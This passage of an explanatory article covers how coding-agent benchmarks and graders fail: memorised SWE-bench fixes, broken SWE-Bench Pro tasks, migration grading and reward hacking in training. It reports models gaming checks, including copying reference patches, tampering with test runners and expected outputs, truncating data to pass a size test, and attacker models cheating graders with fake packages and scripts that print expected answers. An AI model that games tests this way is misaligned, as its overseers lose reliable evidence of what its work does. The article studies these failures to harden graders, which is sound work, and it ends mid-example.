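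The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, then wrote that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the best published score had risen by 6 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Differences of a few points between leading models could therefore come from what was in their training data. These figures don't prove that memorization produced the rise, because an agent can also guess an unstated detail or infer it from the repository, as Aggarwal and Hu point out.

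OpenAI also used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorised tasks and fixes. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the change to the pattern that checks usernames. GPT-5 could see the reference patches and might have revealed answers, so a second model checked for that. The published examples were selected by hand, so they show that memorisation happens but not how often.

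OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the July audit

The data company Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro with both problems in mind. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how people rewrote each task description and added requirements based on the tests, along with the names of any classes and functions the tests expect. For the pylint task, those names would have included `get_annotation`. Annotators also removed target tests that were too broad or irrelevant. Scale AI took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse the code, to discourage AI companies from training on it.

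The best model solved 23.3% of the 731 public tasks in 2025. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an automated filter on the 731 tasks, which flagged 286 as suspicious. Agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared, so both counts could be too low.

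OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, descriptions that mislead, and tests that check too little. The added requirements also caused errors. In one task from the OpenLibrary project, according to The Decoder, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

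The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The agents gave this as the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69).

### How an agent can pass 80% when 30% is broken

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes and 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, the agent must have passed at least 56 of them, and more if it failed any sound tasks.

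| | 200 broken tasks | 249 broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, if it passed every sound task | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks passed, if it passed 90% of sound tasks | 109 | 153 |

Weak tests make a task easier, which explains some of these passes. But even if the agent passed all 30 or 69 tasks with weak tests, at least 26 or 36 of its passes would be on tasks broken in other ways, so a broken task is not necessarily impossible to pass.

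An agent may happen to make the same choice as the original developer. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions passed an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged, compared with 88% of the rest. Some task descriptions also revealed the solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites one that specified the try-catch block to change and the function containing it.

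Copying the reference patch is the surest way to pass a strict test, because the tests were written around that patch. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub word for word on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes are 15.6% of the benchmark, though some may have been on sound tasks. Blocking the web doesn't remove what a model has memorised. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score on the model's launch page.

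### Scale AI's repairs

Scale AI in effect responded in October 2026, when Dan and colleagues released a revised version of the benchmark with the company Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89.

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
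| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Grader or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is far above OpenAI's estimate, but most of the 228 repairs in the fifth row only changed files used for grading, such as the script that selects which tests to run. The first two rows, which contain 156 tasks (21% of the benchmark), are closer to what OpenAI was looking for.

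Dan and colleagues corrected instructions to match sound tests, but never changed tests to match instructions. If the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task. During the main review, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve each corrected task from the new instructions. They accepted the correction only if that solution passed the tests.

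One task was to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name couldn't be read, agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent solved the task until the instructions mentioned removing the `.app` ending. All five systems tested after that change solved it.

Claude Opus 5 now solves 638 of the 642 remaining tasks, so over-strict tests can account for at most four failures. The 99.4% score is much weaker evidence about how often wrong patches pass. It may also partly reflect memorization, since the fixes are older than the models, and instructions that now spell out details an agent once had to work out.

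### Why a pull request's tests make a poor specification

The developer who fixes the web shop's bug writes a test to confirm the fix and to stop a colleague from undoing it. Importing `FREE_FROM` is harmless, because the constant will be in the code whenever the test runs. The test becomes unfair only when somebody uses it to grade a different fix by someone who has never seen the first. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* makes the same distinction about error messages: requiring the project's exact wording is fair in a regression test, but wrong for grading someone who was never told the wording.

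The description has a similar problem. OpenAI points out that issues and pull requests develop through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The agent receives only the original complaint, but the tests check for what the developers eventually agreed on.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* measured how often tests reject reasonable fixes in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built from pull requests much as SWE-bench was. Two language models rated every check in the target tests. When a check looked unfair, an agent wrote an alternative fix and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that at least one model still considered reasonable. In about half of those cases, the tests required behaviour that the issue never requested. Requirements for unstated names, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in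 about a fifth.

The flaws were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct work, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding one sentence to the description of moto-4846 raised the model's successes on that task from zero to seven out of eight attempts. A benchmark that keeps only the tasks current agents fail will therefore tend to select broken tasks.

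### Would purpose-written tasks be better?

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, it asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Datacurve's DeepSWE already fits that description. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects. The solutions were never added to the projects, so an agent can't find them in a repository's later history. Its hand-written checks test what the program does, not how the code is arranged.

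Datacurve's comparison from May 2026 favours this approach. VentureBeat reports a false-rejection rate of 1.1% for DeepSWE and 24% for SWE-Bench Pro, though Datacurve's website gives 25% for SWE-Bench Pro. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, but the comparison used only 30 tasks from each benchmark, so a few unusually strict ones could shift these rates a lot. It is still believable that SWE-Bench Pro has the higher rate, because OpenAI and Scale AI both found many over-strict tasks in it.

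The evidence on false acceptance is less favourable. In the *Veritas* audit, a reference patch with a piece missing received full marks on a third of DeepSWE's tasks. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, including DeepSWE and two others designed to avoid weak tests. An agent compared each patch with the task's stated requirements and wrote new tests for any requirement the patch seemed to violate. A new test counted only if the reference patch passed it and a second agent agreed that the task description called for the tested behaviour. Of the passing attempts, 34.4% failed at least one test that counted.

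In one DeepSWE task, a program had to save compressed snapshots, and the test checked that one file was smaller than another. An agent's patch simply cut off the end of the compressed data when it was too long:

```go
if len(compData) >= len(baseComp) {
    compData = compData[:len(baseComp)-1]
}
```

The shortened file passes, but nobody can decompress it. A better test would open the snapshot and compare its contents with the original.

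The 34.4% covers all five benchmarks and depends on how models interpreted the task descriptions, so it isn't DeepSWE's error rate. Still, it makes Datacurve's figure of 0.3% false acceptances look optimistic. Tasks written from scratch can avoid names that only one developer would choose, and at first they have no public answer for a model to remember. But thinking of every behaviour worth checking is as hard for a new task as for an old one.

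Repairing old tasks takes much less work than writing new ones. Scale AI's engineers spent 404 hours in total reviewing the 200 tasks that its last round of automated audits had flagged, whereas Cognition's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. However, the solutions to old tasks remain public, and new tasks may lose their advantage once their solutions circulate and enter training data.

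Ganhotra argues that any published score should come with an audit trail, including what the reviewers removed, the tests' unstated requirements, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't exclude the tasks OpenAI considers broken and recalculate a model's score.

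## Checking that the requested change was made, 2026

In a migration, every test usually passes before the agent starts, so there are no target tests like SWE-bench's to show that the change was made. Researchers at Einsia.AI and Tsinghua University built *SWE Refactor Bench*, released in August 2026, to address this problem.

In each of its 20 tasks, an agent must move a whole open-source project to another programming language (7 tasks), framework (7), platform (3) or build tool (3). One task is to rewrite the compression library zlib from C to Java, and another is to move Google's Gson library from Maven to Gradle. The agent gets the original repository, the tools for both the old and the new technology, and 6 to 30 hours to work without internet access.

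### Why adding tests doesn't help

The argument behind the benchmark has four steps.

1. When a task is to preserve behaviour, the original program defines what is correct. A test runs the original on some input and records the result, and the migrated program must produce the same result.
2. The original therefore passes every test of this kind, because its own output is the expected answer.
3. An agent can submit the original repository untouched. It gets full marks and has done none of the work.
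4. Adding tests doesn't change this, because the original passes each new test for the same reason.

Let rate(*R*, *T*) be the share of the tests in *T* that repository *R* passes, and let *R*₀ be the original repository. Then rate(*R*₀, *T*) = 1 for every possible *T*.

This is a different problem from a weak test suite. The web shop's bad patch `total > 49` passes only because nobody wrote a test for an order of 49.50, but no test is missing when the repository is untouched.

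The argument covers only tests on which the old and new programs should give the same result. A grader can also check for a difference that the requested change must produce. *MigrationBench* does this by checking the version number that Java stores in every compiled class. A move from one web framework to another may leave no marker that is as easy to read.

### Two conditions that need different evidence

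A submission to the benchmark must meet two conditions. The *migration condition* is that the new technology builds the delivered program, and the old technology is gone from the repository and from everything the build uses. The *preservation condition* is that the program's observable behaviour is unchanged, including its output and exit codes, the functions a library exports, the responses of a web server and the files an installer writes.

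A migration from C to Rust has to replace the old code and preserve the program's behaviour. An untouched repository preserves the behaviour but hasn't been migrated, and an empty Rust program contains none of the old C but does nothing useful. Running the program can provide evidence that its behaviour was preserved, but evidence that the code was migrated has to come from the source code and the build.

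Suppose the shop's fee function were written in C and the owner wanted it in Rust. These two versions return the same fee for every order:

```rust
// a wrapper: the old C code still does the work
extern "C" { fn old_shipping_fee(total: i32) -> i32; }

pub fn shipping_fee(total: i32) -> i32 {
    unsafe { old_shipping_fee(total) }
}

// a rewrite
pub fn shipping_fee(total: i32) -> i32 {
    if total >= 50 { 0 } else { 5 }
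}
```

The researchers describe four typical submissions that a grader has to tell apart.

| Submission | Behavioural tests | Migrated |
|---|---|---|
| The old code, copied into a file with a new suffix | pass | no |
| A wrapper that calls the old code | pass | no |
| Some functions rewritten, others still calling the old code | may pass | no |
| Everything rewritten, with changed behaviour | fail if they cover the change | yes |

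### An audit, recorded checks and six verifiers

The grader works in three stages.

It begins with a *migration audit*. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the original and submitted source code and answers 5 to 10 fixed questions written for that task. One task is to rewrite cmark, a Markdown converter, from C to Rust. Its questions include whether the build still compiles any C and whether the submission links to a ready-made copy of the original. The model answers each question three times independently, and the majority answer is used. It must cite evidence in the code for every failure, and a submission that fails any question fails the audit.

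A submission must then pass every *recorded check* for its task. The researchers created these checks, 130,118 across the 20 tasks, by running the original programs on many inputs and storing the results.

Six *verifiers* check each submission that gets this far. Each verifier is a coding agent with an hour to work and access to both versions of the source. Five of them search an assigned area, such as a library's exported functions, and the sixth can search anywhere. A verifier can reject the submission only by writing a test that passes on the original and fails on the migrated program. The failure must occur three times in a row, which helps exclude flaky tests.

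ChartMuseum, a server that stores packages for the Kubernetes system, shows what verifiers can find. The task was to replace its web framework, Gin, with a smaller library called chi. ChartMuseum accepts uploads in two formats and chooses between them by reading a line in the request called `Content-Type`. The original cuts this line off at the first space or semicolon, but one migrated version cut it off only at the semicolon. Consider this line, which has a space before the semicolon:

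```
Content-Type: multipart/form-data ; boundary=abc
```

The original reads `multipart/form-data`. The migrated version reads it with a trailing space, so it doesn't recognize the format and sends the upload to the wrong function. The researchers didn't know about this detail of Gin when they recorded the checks.

Requiring a runnable test is a good rule because anyone can repeat the test, whereas a model's opinion that two programs differ may be wrong. A counterexample still doesn't show that the difference matters, since few clients may ever send the input that exposes it, such as an extra space. The benchmark therefore lists which kinds of difference count. For cmark, verifiers may search 15 areas and must ignore 11, including the internal layout of data and behaviour that the original also gets wrong.

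### The score

The three stages combine into one formula:

score = *g* × *r* × (0.4 + 0.6 × *s*/6)

Here *g* is 1 if the submission passes the audit and 0 otherwise, *r* is 1 if it passes every recorded check and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the number of verifiers that find no counterexample. If two of the six verifiers find a counterexample, *s* is 4 and the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8. A submission counts as *accepted* only if none of the six verifiers finds a counterexample.

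The formula treats similar faults very differently. A submission scores zero if a recorded check catches a fault, but loses only 0.1 if a single verifier catches it. The researchers give partial credit because six verifiers finding nothing is better evidence than one finding nothing. That reasoning applies to submissions that nobody has broken, but one repeatable counterexample is enough to show that a program isn't an exact replacement.

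The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its "xhigh" effort setting, scored 47.0 out of 100, with five of its 20 submissions accepted. Those five contribute 25 points and the other 22 come from submissions with a demonstrated fault, so the number accepted is easier to interpret than the score.

### 520 attempts, 28 accepted

Eight models, four of them at several effort settings, made 520 attempts in total. The researchers ran the recorded checks on every submission, including those that failed the audit.

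| | Passed every recorded check | Failed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 88 | 252 | 340 |
| Failed the audit | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 118 | 402 | 520 |

The 30 submissions in the lower left preserved the recorded behaviour but, according to the audit, had not migrated. They make up a quarter of the 118 that passed every check. The researchers call this failure *blindness*, meaning that the tests can't detect it. Agents made the opposite mistake much more often: 252 submissions migrated but broke something.

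Verifiers then found counterexamples for 60 of the 88 submissions that had passed both stages, leaving 28. A grader that used only the recorded checks would have accepted 118, more than four times as many.

| Kind of migration | Attempts | Passed the audit | Also passed every check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tool | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
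| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |

Over half of the build-tool migrations passed every recorded check, probably because changing the build tool leaves most of the program's own code alone. The verifiers still found failures in 28 of the 34 that passed. Language migrations replace all the code, and most of them failed the recorded checks.

The number of submissions that survive also depends on the verifiers. The two that used Claude Opus 5 broke 55.7% and 53.4% of the 88 submissions, while the other four broke between 21.6% and 26.1%. Without those two, 46 submissions would have been accepted. The same work will therefore score lower as verifiers improve, which makes scores from different years hard to compare unless the verifiers stay the same.

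### Can a model judge whether a migration happened?

Two software-engineering researchers who hadn't worked on the benchmark judged 156 submissions from six tasks, without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model: migrated | Model: not migrated |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: migrated | 75 | 14 |
| Humans: not migrated | 2 | 65 |

The humans agreed with the model on 140 of the 156 cases (89.7%). If the humans were right every time, the audit wrongly rejected 14 of the 89 real migrations (15.7%) and wrongly accepted 2 of the 67 others (3.0%).

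These errors had little effect on the final results. Of the 14 submissions that the model judged too strictly, 12 also failed a recorded check. Of the two it judged too leniently, one failed a recorded check and verifiers broke the other. But the other two overly strict verdicts affect the count of blind submissions. Of these 30 submissions, 15 came from the six tasks, and the humans considered two of those 15 to be real migrations. If the same share holds for the other tasks, about four of the 30 were real migrations.

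The humans used the same questions as the model, so their agreement with the model shows that it applies the questions much as people would, but not that the questions are the right ones.

A model may also answer the same question differently from one reading to the next. Its three answers were unanimous on 96.3% of the questions, but a submission must pass every question, so a split vote on just one can decide whether it passes. Of the 340 submissions that passed the audit, 35 had at least one question decided by two votes to one.

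GPT-5.6 Sol also judged its own submissions and those of a related model. It passed 57.1% of the submissions by GPT models and 72.5% of the others, so it showed no obvious favouritism. It could still have favoured the GPT models if their work was worse than the gap in pass rates suggests.

### All or nothing

The researchers require every recorded check to pass, and they defend this rule with examples of submissions that failed only one. Four models passed 21,768 of 21,769 checks when moving a blogging site from the Vue framework to React. Their versions left out the `/#/` that the original site puts in its addresses, which the researchers say breaks every bookmark and shared link. Five models passed 380 of 381 checks for PyCryptodome, a cryptography library, but left the package's description empty, so its public download page would have been blank.

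Both are real faults that users would notice. A reviewer could report each in one sentence and an agent could probably fix it quickly, yet the submissions score the same as one that doesn't build. Among the 340 migrated submissions, 58% passed at least 99% of their checks, but only 26% passed all of them.

The best configuration passed an average of 92.8% of the recorded checks, which gives some idea of how close it came. The audit is still necessary, because an untouched repository would pass 100% of them.

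Unfair checks also do more harm under a stricter rule. The researchers confirmed that each original program passes its own checks, but they didn't write a reference solution for any task. So for the 13 tasks without an accepted submission, nobody has shown that a program built on the new technology can meet every requirement. In three of those tasks, no attempt passed all the recorded checks. The agents may not be good enough yet, or the checks may be unfair. In the SWE-Gym training tasks, unfair tests were most common where a model never succeeded. A person could settle the question for a task by completing the migration, but that would be expensive.

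### Rules, inventories and instructions

A grader can replace some of the model's judgment with fixed rules about the code. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 large refactorings by human developers, which changed 92 files on average. For each task, an agent wrote *reductive* rules, which describe patterns in the old code that the developer removed entirely, and *additive* rules, which describe patterns that the developer introduced. Each task has 93 rules on average.

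The score is the share of rules a submission satisfies. It is zero if more tests fail or fewer pass than in the normal runs of the old code and the developer's version. An untouched repository still contains every unwanted pattern and none of the wanted ones, so it satisfies no rules and scores zero even though its tests pass. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 satisfied 89.3% of the rules on average, met the test condition in 76.0% of the tasks, and had a combined score of 69.6%.

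Rules give the same result every time, but they can be too specific. If the shop's owner asked for the free-shipping limit to become a named constant, a rule might look for `FREE_FROM` and reject `FREE_SHIPPING_LIMIT`. Thillen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by hiding the developer's code from the agent that wrote the rules. They still estimate that guessing affects about half of the additive rules in a version of the benchmark where agents receive only a vague description of the area to improve. Rules can also be too lenient, because an additive rule is satisfied if its pattern occurs even once.

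An audit can look for missing parts as well as leftover ones. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that translates repositories into another language. A translation must build, pass tests fixed in advance, and have a real counterpart for every part of the original within the agreed scope. The paper notes that no test asserts that a component exists, so a program can pass the whole suite while missing a part that the tests never use.

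Their system translated a 15,554-line program that manages optical modules in network switches from Python to Rust. A model with no file-editing tool then compared the two versions and found four behaviours that the translation lacked and none of the 105 tests covered. One was the original's set of command-line options. The system added the missing behaviours to its task list and continued, whereas *SWE Refactor Bench* would reject the submission. Someone could have written a test for each of these omissions, but not for an untouched repository.

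A script can do part of this comparison without a model, by listing the functions in both versions and reporting any that lack a counterpart. It's harder to automate deciding whether the counterpart does the work or is just an empty function with the right name.

Telling agents not to take shortcuts is easier than checking for them, but it doesn't help the grader detect them. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tells agents not to wrap the original program or copy in an existing implementation, but scores them only on whether the result builds and how many hidden tests it passes. Each agent starts with an empty folder, so it gets no credit if it does nothing. But one task is to rewrite jq, a data-processing tool, from C to Go, and a Go version called gojq already exists. Because agents have network access for downloading packages, one could break the rules by downloading gojq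 and adding a thin wrapper, and still score well.

### Should a line-by-line translation into Rust count as a failure?

Five of the 30 blind submissions contain no C. They translate cmark into Rust statement by statement, and they passed all 4,184 recorded checks. They failed one of the audit's eight questions, whether Rust is "the implementation". For one of them, written by Claude Opus 5, the model's explanation was that the Rust reproduces the C program's hand-managed pointers, with the same names in the same order.

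Developers often choose Rust because its compiler rejects many memory errors, such as using a piece of memory after the program has released it. The compiler can't rule out these errors in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for avoiding them. A literal translation from C tends to need a lot of `unsafe` code, so it can keep the old errors and lose much of the benefit of switching. DARPA, the US defence research agency, wants its programme for translating C into Rust to produce code with the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's work, which would remove this whole class of security flaws.

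Some experienced developers deliberately start with a literal translation. Andreas Kling, who founded the Ladybird web browser, used coding agents to translate about 25,000 lines of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (2026), Kling says he required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Keeping the old structure made that possible, and the translation caused no regressions in more than 65,000 tests. He acknowledges that the code isn't idiomatic Rust and plans to simplify it once the team is comfortable retiring the C++ version.

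Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, made the same choice for 535,496 lines of Zig code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) considered a mechanical translation the least risky approach. Claude did most of the work in 11 days, and about 4% of the resulting code is in `unsafe` blocks. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude, so it has an interest in the project looking successful. heise's *AI Porting* reports complaints from other developers that the heavy use of `unsafe` undermines Rust's safety benefit and that the team changed some old tests so the Rust version would pass.

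Bun's translation passed the full test suite on every platform before the team merged it, and users and developers later found 19 regressions. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but do different things. Here is one in simplified form:

```
// Zig: always adds the file
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == index);

// Rust: adds the file only in debug builds
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == index);
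```

Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from the version that users receive, so that version never adds the file. A literal translation therefore still needs thorough behavioural tests, but it can gain some of Rust's protection immediately. The translation copied an old bug that could write just past the end of a list. When another error in the port exposed the bug, Rust stopped the program before the write happened.

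The cmark results suggest why a team might want to translate first and redesign later. Only five of the 26 attempts passed every recorded check, and all five were literal translations. The six attempts that passed the audit each failed at least one of those checks.

Whether the five should fail depends on what the agent was asked to do. They appear to meet the benchmark's migration condition as written, since Rust builds the program and the C is gone. If the agent was asked only for that, rejecting them is a mistake. If the owner wanted memory safety, the rejection is right, but that requirement should be in the task and the grader should measure it directly. One measure is the share of code in `unsafe` blocks, which Sumner reports for Bun. The limit for cmark couldn't be zero, because C programs must still be able to call the library.

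Counting the five as migrations would barely change the overall results. At most 33 submissions would be accepted instead of 28, and the average score across all attempts would rise from 13.4 by less than one point. Rejecting them would matter more if the grader supplied a training reward, because an agent would learn to avoid the approach that Kling and Sumner considered safest. A benchmark could instead set two tasks, one to translate the program and pass every recorded check, and another to reduce the `unsafe` code without failing any check.

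## Strengthening the checks, 2026: repaired graders, mutation and proofs

Wrong verdicts distort benchmark scores. In *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, they also affect the model's later behaviour, because training discourages correct work that was rejected and encourages incorrect work that was accepted.

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts use a shortcut that passes 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 40% of the time. Shortcuts then make up 4.4% of the passes. If the shortcut's share of attempts in each new round equals its share of passes in the previous one, more than half of attempts use it after five rounds. Real training is less direct, but a shortcut that is too rare to matter in a benchmark can still become dominant during training if it passes more often than honest attempts.

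### Penalizing shortcuts during training

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that no fixed grader stays reliable under this pressure. Every grader only approximates what the user wants, and a stronger model finds more of the cases where the two differ. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of the user's intent. Language-model judges cover more of it but are easier to exploit. Human experts cover intent well and are hard to exploit, but they can't review millions of attempts. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the grader as the model improves.

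The team looked for seven shortcut behaviours in the training runs of the model Qwen-Turbo. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Overall, 60.0% of the runs passed.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
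| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with what the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two kinds of lookup were associated with above-average pass rates. The team infers that its precautions had removed much of the advantage from the other five. But models may tamper with tests mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, which would lower the pass rate for tampering even if it sometimes worked.

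The team then added a *behaviour monitor* to the training. It checks each run's commands, network requests and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request, and reduces the reward if it finds a match. An AI reviewer periodically reads recent runs and adds new patterns to the list.

The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. The "all passes" columns add the flagged passes to the unflagged ones.

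| Benchmark | Unflagged passes, no monitor | Unflagged passes, monitor | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 54.0% | 50.4% |

The monitored model scores lower on all three benchmarks but is probably the better programmer. A developer who looked only at pass rates would have picked the other model. However, the same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it doesn't detect would count as honest work.

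Other kinds of grader also had weaknesses. When a language model judged web pages from their code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to write increasingly long code to raise its score. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem. Agents that evaluated whole programs sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or made excuses for failing tests. Making the instructions more detailed raised the evaluator's success at picking the best of several programs from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions, but the fifth and most detailed version lowered it to 59.6%.

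### A loop of attack, repair and review

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates the repair of graders. The researchers first asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks and found successful cheats for 409 of them (22%). A single task often had several weaknesses. For example, one task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, or replacing the program that lists the screen sizes with a script that prints the expected answer.

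The method starts by isolating the grader from the agent's environment, then repeats these steps up to 15 times:

1. An attacker reads the grader's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
2. A fixer studies the successful attack and changes the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files that the grader accepts from the agent.
3. A reviewer rejects the change if it weakens a real check or alters what the task requires.
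4. The changed grader must still pass every stored honest solution.
5. A fresh solver, which sees only the task's instructions, must solve the task and pass.

If a change fails step 3, 4 or 5, the fixer tries again. Otherwise the next attack targets the repaired grader.

Steps 4 and 5 are meant to prevent false rejections. Stored solutions alone can't do this, because a new solver may solve the task differently. In the pytorch-model-cli task, one repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but blocked a file that a new solution needed. The fresh solver failed, and the fixer restored the file.

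A task from the astronomy library Astropy shows why one round of repair isn't enough. After isolation, the grader still copied the agent's whole folder, including any tests the agent had replaced. The fixer limited the copy to one source file and added its own tests. The attacker then used that file to disable the function that compares results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that one too. Later attacks made up answers for the test inputs, skipped tests or ended the program early, and each led to another repair. Claude Opus 5 failed to cheat the final grader in three attempts, even though it could read the grader. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version the fixer had repaired only once, after seeing a batch of attacks.

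The attacker, fixer and solver for these tasks all used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Opus 5. These are Opus 5's results on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, as shares of attempts:

| | Original grader | Isolated | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Successful attacks, no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Successful attacks, given published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
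| Successful attacks, with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

A weaker model can thus protect a grader against a stronger one, as long as the stronger one can't read the grader's code. A stronger model that can read the code still exploits the grader in most attempts. Training falls between these two cases, since a model normally can't see the code but can learn from thousands of rewards. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested the repaired graders in training.

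Removing all three safeguards in steps 3 to 5 lowered the share of ordinary attempts that passed to 71.2%. The success rate of attacks with the grader's code also fell, to 57.5%, so a team that measured only attacks would have preferred the grader that rejects more honest work. Removing the fresh solver alone made no real difference to ordinary attempts (91.5%), perhaps because the other two safeguards catch most bad repairs.

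The results were more mixed on SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks. The loop cut Opus 5's unaided attacks from 90.1% to 35.1%, but ordinary passes by Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%. Some of those lost passes may be false rejections, and others may have been cheats that the original grader accepted. The method also needs a solver that can already do the task, so it can't yet protect tasks that are too hard for the model doing the repairs.

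### Breaking the code to test the tests

When an agent's job is to write tests, the grader must distinguish good tests from useless ones. *Mutation checking* does this by running the tests on deliberately broken code, like the mutants in SWE-ABS, and requiring them to fail. Suppose an agent writes three tests for the web shop's repaired function. The table shows how they respond to four deliberate faults.

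| Fault | Order of 20 must cost 5 | Order of 80 must cost 0 | Order of 50 must cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function does nothing | fails | fails | fails |
| `return 0` for every order | fails | passes | passes |
| `total > 50` | passes | passes | fails |
| `total > 49` | passes | passes | passes |

A failing test is the desired result here. All three tests fail when the function does nothing, but only one fails for `total > 50`, and none fails for `total > 49`. If the shop sold everything in whole euros, `total > 49` would behave the same as the correct code, and no test could detect it. Such harmless mutants are a nuisance because somebody has to work out that they don't reveal a gap in the tests.

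*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to 90 test-writing tasks. The agent's tests must pass on the working code, then fail after the grader replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing useful. In a task from the document manager paperless-ngx, the grader replaced an email-processing function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 had tested the function on messages already marked as read, where the correct function also returns 0 and changes nothing. Its tests passed on the stub, so the submission failed. The reference tests use unread messages and check that the function marks, moves or deletes them.

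A stub is about the largest fault possible, so it exposes only tests that would accept almost anything. This test of the shop's function would satisfy the check:

```python
def test_large_order():
    assert shipping_fee(80) is not None
```

The test fails on an empty function, as required, but it would still pass if the function returned a shipping fee of 5,000 euros. Introducing smaller faults, such as `total > 50`, would reveal this weakness, but each fault requires another test run.

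*SWE Atlas* covers part of this gap with a written list of cases that the tests must include, and a language model checks the tests against it. Models passed the mutation check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they satisfied the list. The best system, GPT-5.4 in Codex, completed 44.4% of the test-writing tasks. The benchmark also has 70 refactoring tasks. Every model would score between 60% and 80% on these if only tests counted, but none completed more than 48.6% when the grader also checked things like whether the old code had been removed.

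### Proofs cover every input, but only the stated property

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover all of them. In Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, the shop's rule might look like this, with the proof itself left out:

```lean
def shippingFee (total : Nat) : Nat :=
  if total ≥ 50 then 0 else 5

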